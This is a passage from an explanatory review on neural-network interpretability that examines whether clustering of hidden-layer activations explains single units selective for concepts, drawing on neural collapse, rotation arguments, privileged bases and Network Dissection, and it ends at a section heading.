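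In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective units by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged such selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impairs them. It concludes that selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding networks.

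That claim goes further than the experiment supports. Training a network without selective units shows that another solution exists, but an ordinary network may still depend on its selective units. The experiment also concerned selectivity for *classes*, so it doesn't rule out a need for units that detect features such as snow or wheels. It does undermine any argument that networks form class-selective units because they can't do the task without them.

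Batch normalisation, a common design choice, rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread during training. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, it made units substantially less selective for single classes while increasing the information they carried about classes in general. The selectivity of a network's units therefore depends partly on engineering decisions unrelated to the concepts.

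A unit's selectivity can also be misleading about its function. Martin removed units to find the class for which each mattered most, and compared it with the class for which the unit was most selective. The two were rarely the same, although selectivity and importance were weakly associated. A unit that responds most to one class may mainly help to separate two others, as Kreiman's sports car unit helped to separate faces from houses.

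### Which conditions the cases meet

The evidence is uneven because researchers applied different tests to different units. "Partly" in the table means the unit meets the condition only for a narrower concept, at a high threshold, or within a limited range of inputs.

| Case | Nearly all instances | Whatever form | Almost nothing else | Used by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane unit in a scene classifier | Mostly | Partly: tested on photographs | No, at the tested threshold | Yes for groups of such units |
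| Sentiment unit | Mostly, in film reviews | Partly: varied wording, but only reviews | Untested | Yes, when held at a fixed value |
| Trump unit in CLIP | No rate reported | Yes | Partly: only for the strongest responses | No direct test |
| Horse unit in GPT-J | No rate reported | Partly: linked to pictures and words | No rate reported | Suggested by gradients |
| Python unit in a language model | Suggested by a probe | Unclear | Unclear | Not shown by the probe |
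| Unit 113 in TabPFN | Untested | Untested | No | Untested |

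## What clustering in a hidden layer is

The sentiment unit's values had two peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. Researchers call this clustering, but they also use the word for two patterns that involve the whole layer. A claim that clustering produces grandmother neurons means something different in each case.

### Groups, beams and bands

*Groups* are dense clouds of activation vectors with little between them, and when a layer's vectors form groups, this is called discrete clustering, or quantisation. For example, in a layer of two units, the vectors (1.0, 3.1), (1.1, 3.0) and (0.9, 2.9) form one group, and (3.0, 1.0), (3.1, 1.1) and (2.9, 0.9) form another. Vectors in the same group are less than 0.3 apart, while the centres of the groups are 2.8 apart.

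A *beam* is a set of vectors that share a direction but differ in length. The vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 10) lie on one beam, and (2, 1), (4, 2) and (10, 5) lie on another. Vectors on the same beam can be farther apart than vectors on different beams. The distance from (1, 2) to (5, 10), on the same beam, is 8.9, but the distance from (1, 2) to (2, 1), on the other beam, is only 1.4. The cosine of the angle between two vectors ignores length, and in this example it is 1 within a beam and 0.8 between beams. Many analyses first divide each vector by its length, which shrinks each of these beams to a point and can produce tight groups that were not present in the original vectors.

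*Bands* are gaps and peaks in the outputs of one unit. A unit that gives 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.97 and 0.98 for eight inputs has three bands.

Groups and bands can occur without each other. A layer may have a thousand tight groups, but a unit will show no bands if the groups' centres are spread across its whole range of outputs. Conversely, suppose one unit always outputs 0 or 1, while 999 others vary smoothly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two typical vectors are about 13.41 apart if the first unit gives the same output for both and 13.45 apart if it doesn't, so a method based on distances in the whole layer would miss that unit's two bands.

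### Finding clusters and testing for them

The usual way to look for groups is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It always produces k clusters, whether or not the data contain any. For the six vectors on the two beams, the tightest division into two puts the four short vectors in one cluster and the two long ones in the other, which splits each beam between the clusters.

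A clustering therefore needs a test. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score that compares how tight a cluster is with how well it is separated from others. For each point,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the mean distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, divided into two pairs, have an average silhouette of 0.90. Points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, yet dividing them into two pairs still gives 0.47. A moderately positive silhouette is thus no proof of clusters.

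Comparing the data with unclustered data deals with this problem. *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) introduced the gap statistic, which compares the spread within clusters with the spread expected from reference data that have no clusters. For a hidden layer, good reference data have the same averages and correlations between units as the real vectors but form a single cloud. Otherwise, a long, thin cloud could pass as two clusters because it is easy to cut in half.

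Pictures are less reliable. UMAP, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page, links each vector to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones lie close together and unlinked ones move apart. Every vector has nearest neighbours, even in a smooth cloud. Few links cross a patch that is sparse by chance, so UMAP can widen it into a visible gap and split one cloud into separate groups. This is more likely when the number of neighbours is low. The width of the gaps is also a poor guide to distances in the layer. One can check a picture by drawing the reference data with the same settings and measuring the supposed groups in the original space. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lays a grid over a map of this sort and averages the vectors in each cell, so its cells come from the grid and are not clusters.

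### Clusters and bands in early networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences built from 29 words. At each step, the network's 150 hidden units received the current word and their own outputs from the previous step. Each word was encoded as a list of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so the encoding made "cat" no more like "mouse" than like "smash".

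After training, Elman averaged the activation vectors for each word over all its contexts and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest items or groups until they form a single tree. The tree divided into verbs and nouns, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into human and nonhuman.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaged vectors for words of the same category could resemble each other even without learning, because the hidden vectors depend on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow similar words. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual vectors and found no instance of one word in another word's branch. This answers part of the objection, but an untrained network might give the same result, because each word has its own input weights and these affect the hidden units. Running the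 same analysis on an untrained copy of the network would be a better control.

In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", whose input weights had never been trained. Without further learning, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree because it appeared in the same contexts.

None of these groups required a unit for each word or category. Elman described the code as distributed.

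In 1995, István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three co-authors studied single hidden units in a network that judged 576 simple logical arguments. According to Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, they recorded the output of each of the ten hidden units for every argument, plotted each unit's outputs as dots along a line, and looked for bands. For each band, they then searched for "definite features", properties shared by every argument in it.

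Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each, one band fewer than the unit Martin reproduces from this network. Arguments with "or" gave a mean output of 0.03, those with "if … then" 0.11, and those with "not both … and" 0.82. This unit was unusually simple. In hidden unit 3, by contrast, 456 arguments fell into a band near zero and had no definite feature in common.

The network's answers also depended on combinations of bands. Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination across all ten units. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, a reply to Berkeley, makes a similar point about a network trained on family relationships, whose bands worked together even when each had a simple meaning.

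These networks used a Gaussian activation function, which gives a large output only when the weighted sum is close to one value. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, note that bands were not typical of standard networks with an S-shaped function, so the activation function may contribute as much to the bands as the task does.

Language models may have something similar. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Haider and co-authors, who found that different concepts occupied largely separate ranges of a single unit's activation. The tests used text classification datasets, each with a limited set of classes, so other kinds of text might fill the gaps between the ranges.

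### Neural collapse

The clearest evidence for groups in a whole layer comes from image classifiers late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets. They kept training the networks long after they had classified almost all the training images correctly, and measured the activation vectors in the last hidden layer. They called the pattern they found "neural collapse".

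What shrinks is the spread within each class. A researcher can track it with the ratio

variance within classes / variance between class means

Suppose a layer has one unit, and two classes have means of 0 and 10. If the standard deviation within each class is 1, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1/25 = 0.04. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the ratio is 0.0004, and each class is nearly a point. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) gives a version of this ratio for layers with many units, which uses the covariances between units. Other papers use slightly different formulas, so their values are not directly comparable.

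What spreads out is the set of class means. Subtract the average of all K class means from each one. In the collapsed state the resulting vectors have equal lengths and form equal angles. Their cosine follows from a short calculation. Scale each vector to length 1 and let c be the cosine between any two of them. The vectors add up to zero, because they are centred, so the squared length of their sum is

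K + K(K − 1)c = 0

which gives c = −1/(K − 1). No arrangement of K vectors can make all the angles between them larger.

| Classes (K) | Cosine | Angle between class means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the means are almost at right angles to each other. The condition fixes the figure's shape but not its orientation relative to the units' axes.

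The output layer's weights for each class also come to point in the same direction as that class's mean, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is closest to the activation vector.

One explanation treats the last hidden layer's vectors as if training could place them anywhere. If their lengths are limited, the loss is lowest when all members of a class are at one point and the classes are as far apart as possible. This explanation leaves out the earlier layers, which have to produce the vectors from real images. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) includes those layers and proves that the best solutions for both architectures are approximately collapsed, and more nearly so in deeper networks, although training may not reach them.

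Collapse is most complete on the training images and in the last hidden layer. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network collapsed on its training images but not on test images, and describes collapse as a matter of optimisation, not generalisation. Earlier layers are less compressed. According to *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the spread within classes falls from layer to layer. In the networks it analyses, which have no activation functions, the total compression depends mainly on the number of layers divided by their width.

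### When collapse occurs

Collapse depends on how the network is trained. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 training runs with several optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes. Collapse required weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The optimiser Adam, which adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling it, often produced collapse, but AdamW, which applies the pull separately, did not.

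A layer trained with AdamW can still have groups. In one network trained on pictures of clothing, the measure of spread within classes fell by 99.5% with Adam and by 97.2% with AdamW. The deviation of the class means from a symmetrical arrangement fell by 64% with Adam but only 32% with AdamW. A layer can therefore have fairly tight groups without full neural collapse. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the measures level off above zero in any finite training, so there is no strict criterion for when collapse has happened.

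Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, studied the timing of neural collapse in small networks. One network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, reached 100% accuracy on its training images within ten passes through the data. But its ratio of spread within classes to spread between them stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes. Switching to squared error after 200 passes brought the ratio below 0.01 in deeper ReLU networks, while tanh networks levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08. Too much weight decay also prevented collapse. Papyan and colleagues did observe collapse with cross-entropy, using a different optimiser, so the long stall probably reflects Rupa's set-up.

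Rupa also found that collapse occurred when the average length of the activation vectors had fallen to a value specific to the network and data set. When she multiplied the vectors' length by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, the average returned to that value. The length changed along with the collapse, so it can be used to identify the collapsed state but is of little use for predicting it.

### Groups in language models

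A language model is also a classifier if each possible next token counts as a class, but it doesn't meet the usual conditions for collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small models on simple stories with 29,233 different tokens. A symmetrical arrangement of K class means needs at least K − 1 dimensions, but the models had at most 1,024. Some tokens were far more common than others, and training lasted no more than ten passes through the data. The same context could also lead to different tokens, so identical activation vectors belonged to different classes. For example, a comma followed "Once upon a time" in only about three-quarters of cases.

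These models did not reach collapse, but larger models and longer training still reduced the spread within classes and spaced the class means more evenly. The tendency towards collapse thus extends beyond image classifiers.

Groups found without labels are harder to judge. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used k-means to sort 25,000 activation vectors from gpt-oss-20b, one for each sentence of the model's reasoning, into 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves other points unassigned, classed 77.1% of the vectors as noise. The 12 clusters may therefore divide a mostly continuous cloud, but the analysis kept 100 dimensions, and dense regions are hard to detect in that many. In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), k-means clusters of the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input had silhouettes of only 0.003 to 0.075, and the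 paper does not treat them as well separated.

### Clusters and concepts

Even a well-separated cluster may not correspond to a concept that interests anyone. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers inserted concepts into a model's activity at ten positions in its input. The resulting activation vectors, averaged over several contexts, formed ten clear clusters in one layer, one for each position rather than each concept. Clusters in an image network could likewise reflect colour or background.

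Purity measures how well a cluster matches a set of labels. It is the share of the cluster's members that belong to its most common label. Suppose 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs form two clusters of 100:

| Cluster | Cats | Dogs | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | all indoors |
| B | 30 | 70 | all outdoors |

Both clusters have a purity of 70% for the animal and 100% for the setting. Purity resembles the exclusivity condition for a grandmother neuron. The other condition, that the neuron responds to nearly all instances of its concept, corresponds to the share of a concept's instances that fall in one cluster, which is 70% for cats in cluster A. A researcher needs both figures because if every photograph had its own cluster, purity would be 100% but the cats would be spread over 100 clusters.

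The choice of k also determines which concepts appear. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applied k-means to a language model's output weights for each token. When k was 10, one cluster consisted of word stems. When k was 5,000, one cluster contained "bee", "bees" and "Honey", but also "hone".

*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) found low purity in clusters of a language model's key vectors, the vectors that help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. In about 70% of clusters for one type of prompt and 90% for another, no single token made up more than half of the members. But one cluster grouped environmental vocabulary from several passages, so a cluster of mixed tokens may be purer when measured by topic.

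Bands can mix concepts in the same way. Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden units to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible. One band of one unit contained poisonous mushrooms with foul or musty odours and edible ones that smelled of almond or anise. The network separated them by combining this unit's output with another's. Most edible mushrooms had no dedicated unit. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 fell into the lowest band of all four units, and the network classified them as edible because it had detected no sign of poison.

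One concept can also have several clusters. In *Learning Sequential Structure*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network on letter strings generated by a small grammar. The network's activation vectors grouped by the current state of the grammar, and each group divided further by the letters that had led to that state. Whether a state has one cluster or several depends on where the researcher cuts the clustering tree.

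### Sorting the inputs of a polysemantic unit

Cluster analysis can also reveal how a polysemantic unit's inputs differ. The researcher collects the images that activate the unit most strongly, records the activation vector of the *whole layer* for each, and clusters those vectors. If a unit responds to peacocks and vans, its images may fall into two groups. In a layer of three units, the vectors might lie close to these points:

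peacocks: (5, 4, 0)

vans: (5, 0, 4)

The first unit gives 5 for both peacocks and vans, so it is not selective for either. The layer still has a separate cluster for each, and the clusters are 5.7 apart because the other two units respond differently to them. Each cluster's centre gives a direction for its concept, and this direction generally involves many units.

A unit's concepts may be related even if the inputs it responds to form two groups. A unit for curved shapes might respond to bananas and bridges, which the rest of the layer would separate as easily as unrelated concepts. The researcher has to check whether the unit also responds to other curved things. Pichat and colleagues similarly describe a polysemantic unit as combining narrower categories from units in the previous layer, and suggest that the inputs where these categories overlap are more alike.

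The number of groups also depends on how different two sets of images must be for the method to separate them. Raising this threshold slightly can merge three groups into two. Finding a single group is weak evidence that the unit has only one meaning, because the analysis leaves out the unit's weaker responses. These may be to quite different things, as they were for CLIP's East Africa unit.

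## Why clusters do not by themselves make units selective

A unit that responds equally to peacocks and vans can belong to a layer that keeps the two in separate clusters. The same can be true of every unit at once: a layer may have tight, well-separated clusters and no selective unit at all. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether activation vectors form clusters depends on the distances between them.
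2. Rotating the activation space preserves all of those distances.
3. Whether a unit is selective depends on where the vectors lie along its axis, which a rotation changes.

The same clusters can therefore occur with or without selective units, so clusters alone can't explain why a unit is selective.

The second premise follows from the definition of a rotation, which is multiplication by a square matrix R whose transpose reverses it, so that RᵀR = I. For any two vectors x and y,

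|Rx − Ry|² = (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y) = |x − y|²

Rotation doesn't change how well the same k-means clusters fit, their silhouette values, or the ratio of spread within classes to spread between them. It also preserves angles measured from the origin, so the argument applies to beams as well as groups. The argument doesn't apply to the bands of single units, which can appear or disappear under rotation. But explaining a unit's selectivity by its own bands assumes much of what needs explaining, namely that this particular axis separates some inputs from the rest.

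### Four clusters, rotated

Suppose a layer has four units and four tight clusters, each centred on one unit's axis. The 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix contains only 1 and −1, and its rows are at right angles to each other. Dividing it by 2 gives a rotation, which moves the centres as follows:

| Cluster | Centre before rotation | Centre after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
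| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Any two cluster centres are √2 apart both before and after the rotation. Before the rotation, each unit responds to only one cluster. Afterwards, the first unit gives ½ for all four clusters, and each of the others gives ½ for two clusters and −½ for the other two, so no single unit identifies a cluster. With a threshold at zero, the second unit detects every A but also every C, so for clusters of equal size its informedness for A falls from 1 to 0.67.

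The problem grows with the number of clusters. If a Hadamard matrix of size 1,024 transforms 1,024 clusters in the same way, a positive output from any unit except the first leaves 512 possible clusters. But the network need not lose any information. In the small example, the next layer can add the four outputs and halve the sum, which gives 1 for A and 0 for the others.

### Training that leaves the orientation open

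A layer can fully satisfy the definition of neural collapse with its arrangement of clusters in any orientation. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) defines the symmetrical arrangement of class means using a matrix whose only requirement is orthonormal columns (columns of length 1 at right angles to each other), and different choices of matrix orient the arrangement differently. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) likewise finds that the best output weights form this arrangement only "up to some scaling and rotation".

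Contrastive learning is a practical training method with the same freedom. The network receives two altered versions of each image, and training makes their vectors similar while pushing the vectors of other images away. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that if the training objective depends only on distances or dot products between vectors, any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. Such an objective can reward clusters but not the placement of one cluster on each unit's axis. They found that the images that most activated a given output of an ordinary contrastive network often belonged to quite different classes, such as deer and aeroplanes.

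### Why most hidden layers can't rotate freely

One objection is that a hidden layer normally applies an activation function to its weighted sums. Without one, a two-layer network computes W₂W₁x. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that one could then rotate the hidden layer by replacing W₁ with RW₁, and undo the rotation in the next layer by replacing W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, without changing the output.

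ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. For example, it turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the sums are first rotated by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Reversing the rotation then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

The units' axes are then a *privileged basis*, a set of directions that some part of the network treats differently from all others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) generalises the term from work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and attributes such a basis to the activation function or another function in the network. An activation function that singles out directions is anisotropic. An isotropic one treats all directions alike, for example by shortening every vector by an amount that depends only on its length.

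The objection is correct, but it changes the explanation. If clusters lie on the units' axes because ReLU favours those axes, ReLU is part of the reason the units are selective. Clusters explain why the inputs fall into separate groups, but not why a group lies along one unit's axis rather than a diagonal.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee selective units either. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* allows for activation vectors that gather around the privileged directions, avoid them, or show no relation to them. The four rotated clusters illustrate the problem. Applying ReLU to their centres gives

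A: (½, ½, ½, ½)

B: (½, 0, ½, 0)

C: (½, ½, 0, 0)

D: (½, 0, 0, ½)

All four centres are still the same distance apart (0.71), so they form the regular tetrahedron of neural collapse. But the first unit responds to every cluster, and each of the others responds to A and one other cluster. Tight, symmetrical clusters and ReLU together are therefore not enough to make units selective.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe how ReLU can put vectors on an axis. With three units, the weighted sums have eight possible patterns of positive and negative signs. In three of these patterns only one sum is positive, so ReLU sets the other two to zero and the vector lands on the remaining unit's axis. With ten units, only 10 of the 1,024 patterns leave a single unit active. ReLU therefore puts many vectors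 on an axis only if most sums are negative for most inputs. In the network that Klindt and colleagues studied, units whose activity rose and fell less with that of the rest of the layer tended to be more interpretable.

### Do the axes matter to a trained network?

Brown and colleagues tested whether a trained network could adapt to rotated axes. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's sums, before the activation function, in a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then repeated the procedure with the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell considerably, and fell further with each layer, about as much as when the frozen layers were left untrained.

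The trained weights evidently suited the original axes. This doesn't show that the units stood for concepts, since Brown and colleagues didn't measure selectivity. It also doesn't show that the network couldn't have learned with other axes, because the frozen layers couldn't adjust their weights to the rotation.

Networks with different starting weights do not learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two such networks to make the overall match as close as possible. The match hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), however, reports that axes match better than chance across different architectures and training data. The two findings are compatible because *Soft Matching Distance* compares the original axes with randomly rotated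 ones, and axes can match better than that while remaining far from identical.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes privileged axes to the demands of the task, and cites evidence that single units in networks can have the same tuning as single recording sites in brains. If that is right, the task also helps determine which direction a unit responds to, and clustering accounts for even less of the unit's selectivity.

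### Comparing units with random directions

A more direct test compares the selectivity of units with that of random directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet. They picked out the images that most activated a unit and those that lay farthest along a random direction. Both sets seemed equally meaningful. For example, the top images for one digit unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

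The evidence consists of short rows of top images judged by eye, which, as usual, don't show how much activity other images produce. Clusters make this weakness worse. Suppose four clusters, A to D, lie on four axes, and a random direction has weights of 0.3, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5 on those axes. Images in each cluster produce activity roughly equal to that cluster's weight, so all the top images come from B, and precision is 100%. But every image in D produces more than half as much activity as those in B. With tight clusters, nearly any direction will have top images that look alike. Clustering can thus make both units and random directions *look* selective when they aren't.

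In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They scored each unit by its overlap (IoU) with each concept, using the same 4% cut-off as the later study of a scene classifier, but counted a unit as active only for the top 0.5% of its values. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

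The researchers then applied a random rotation to the outputs of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the degree of rotation. The rotated layer could still support exactly the same classifications, because a later layer could reverse the rotation.

This is the four-cluster example in a real network. The rotation preserved every distance, so any clusters in the layer stayed as tight and as far apart as before, yet most of the concept detectors disappeared. A change in clustering therefore can't explain the loss. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two networks.

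The test counts only detectors for concepts on its list. Its threshold of 4% overlap is also low, so most of the lost detectors were probably grandmother neurons only in the weak sense. The result differs from that of Szegedy and colleagues partly because the measures differ. IoU falls when a unit misses instances of a concept or responds to other things, whereas a row of top images shows neither error unless it is severe.

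### Directions that do better than units

Units can be better than random directions without being the best directions available. The longer Network Dissection study found that for most concepts the best unit matched better than the best direction after a random rotation, but 256 random directions are a tiny sample of all the possible ones. Klindt and colleagues instead searched for good directions by running k-means on the activation vectors of an early layer in a 50-layer network and using the cluster centres as directions. They compared the layer's 256 units with the same number of clusters.

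Their interpretability score was the average similarity of the five images that most activated a unit or direction. A separate image network measured the similarity, and its measurements agreed reasonably well with people's judgements for early layers. The cluster directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active elements.

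The score somewhat favours clusters, since k-means groups images that produce similar activity and the score is higher when the top images look similar. Klindt and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a model had to predict which of two images would activate a unit or direction more. The model predicted better for cluster directions than for units, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. Cluster directions also had an advantage before the network was trained, so part of it must come from the images and the architecture. Training mainly changed the basis for these predictions from colour to category.

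The sum of two units' outputs was usually less interpretable than the better unit alone, but for many pairs it was more interpretable. The most interpretable units had the least to gain. This suggests that a few concepts lie close to the axes of single units and many others lie between those axes. The same analysis gave similar results for recordings from 449 sites in monkey visual cortex, where patterns of activity across several sites were easier to interpret than single sites.

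Such findings have led many researchers to treat directions rather than units as the basic elements of a network's code. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic units as a main reason for this change. It also warns against taking directions too literally, because lengthening a vector without changing its direction can switch units in later layers on or off. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that networks generally represent features by overlapping directions, but grants that some prominent features may reliably have dedicated neurons, since face-selective cells are tuned similarly across individuals and species.

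In these tests, the units' axes are better than random ones, which clustering can't explain, but they are often worse than directions that researchers fit to the clusters.

### When clusters are enough

Clusters do produce selective units if two further conditions hold: no activation is ever negative, and the class means are orthogonal (at right angles to each other, measured from the origin). Let p and q be the mean activation vectors of two classes in a layer of n units. Orthogonality means that their dot product is zero:

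p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ = 0

None of the terms can be negative, so none can cancel another, and every term must be zero. So for each unit, at least one of the two class means is zero. The mean of non-negative outputs is zero only if all of them are zero, so the unit is silent for every image in that class and cannot be active for both classes.

The proof needs only non-negative outputs and orthogonal class means to show that a unit is active for at most one class, so this exclusivity holds even if each class is widely scattered. Under full collapse, every image in a class has the same activation vector, so a unit that is active for one of them is active for all of them. Fixing the axes thus contributes to the exclusivity required of a grandmother neuron, while clustering contributes to the requirement that it respond to nearly all instances of its class.

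The rotated clusters have no selective unit before or after ReLU, which shows why both extra conditions matter. Before ReLU, their means are orthogonal but some outputs are negative. ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, but the means are then no longer orthogonal. The dot product of A and B, for example, is ½.

Near-orthogonality is a much weaker condition. Suppose two class means have length 1 and a dot product of 0.01. One unit could still give 0.1 for both classes, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In a layer of 512 units, that is more than twice the root-mean-square output of 0.044. Exact orthogonality also requires at least one unit per class, so a layer of 512 units cannot achieve it for 1,000 classes. The result also covers only the classes in the data.

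### A network that meets the conditions

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that training can lead to this arrangement. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts with very small weights. In their data, any two examples have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't.

Early in training, the weights change direction but hardly grow. Each unit's weights either turn towards the average example of one class or end up where no example activates the unit. A unit aligned with one class gives a positive sum for every example of that class and a negative sum for the others, which ReLU sets to zero. So every unit that stays active completely separates its class from the rest of the training data. The activation vectors within each class converge only later, to a beam rather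 than a point.

In this proof, the units become selective first, and their selectivity helps to produce the collapse within each class. This order counts against the claim that clusters cause selectivity. The trained network has both clusters and selective units, so someone who looked only at it could easily get the causal direction wrong.

The theorem assumes negative dot products between all examples of different classes, which few real data sets have. Images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 came close after Min and colleagues subtracted the average image, and a network they trained on these digits behaved much as the theorem predicts. With more than two classes, the proof also requires every unit's initial weights to lean towards one class, so some of the selectivity is present before training. The theorem covers only training examples.

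Wang and colleagues tested the effect of non-negativity in more realistic networks by adding a ReLU to the output of a contrastive network, leaving the objective otherwise unchanged. This removes most of the freedom to rotate. If two clusters lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only rotation or reflection that moves them and keeps every value non-negative swaps the two units. In theory, if every image belongs to exactly one hidden class and there is one output for each class, the best solution has one active output per image. The proof assumes that the two versions of an image are as unrelated as two separate images of the same class, but altered copies of one photograph are more closely related than that. The hidden classes may also be narrower than the labels. For example, a hidden class might contain only one type of car.

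In the experiments, about 90% of the non-negative network's outputs were zero for any given image, whereas an ordinary contrastive network had almost no zeros. The images that activated an output in the non-negative network were also more likely to share a class. For networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers measured how much information each output carried about an image that the other outputs did not. On their scale, the average for the best 100 outputs was 0.69 in the ordinary network and 3.87 in the non-negative one, but the average for all outputs was nearly the same (0.47 and 0.48). Classifiers built on the two networks' features were about equally accurate, at 68.7% for the ordinary network and 69.4% for the non-negative one.

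The two networks' similar accuracy suggests that they separated the classes about equally well, yet their outputs differed greatly in selectivity. But adding a ReLU does more than rotate the axes, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the clusters were equally tight. Network Dissection is therefore the cleaner test of what happens when only the axes change, while this experiment is better evidence that constraining the axes can make units selective during training.

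### Selective units without clusters

Clusters are not necessary for selectivity either. Suppose the inputs are compass directions, spread evenly around a full circle. A layer receives each direction θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and has 36 ReLU units with preferred directions φ spaced 10° apart. Each unit computes

a = ReLU(cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ − cos 10°) = ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.985)

The result is positive only if θ is less than 10° from φ. The unit with φ = 0° responds to every direction within 10° of north and to no others, so it perfectly detects "roughly north". It is inactive for 94% of inputs. Each of the other units likewise responds only to its own 20° arc.

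The layer has no clusters, because the activation vector moves along a closed loop without a gap as θ goes round the circle. One unit's output falls while the next one's rises. Any k-means boundaries on the loop would be arbitrary. The region cells in face space could work the same way, each responding to a small part of an evenly filled range of faces.

The example relies on a concept that is part of a continuum. People can name "roughly north", but nothing in the inputs marks where it ends. Individual people and most object classes form more distinct groups, and a network that learned a unit for one of these groups might well have clusters too. Those clusters could make it easier for the unit to respond to the whole group and nothing else, even though selectivity in general does not require them.

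## Experiments on activation functions, clusters and single units

Network Dissection rotated a trained layer, and most of the layer's concept detectors disappeared. In 2025, George Bird, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester, instead changed the activation function before training and then looked at where the activation vectors lay. Bird's first study used activation functions that favour directions other than the units' axes, and the second used functions that favour no directions at all. Bird argues from the two studies that the response to activation functions explains grandmother neurons.

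### A rotating cone

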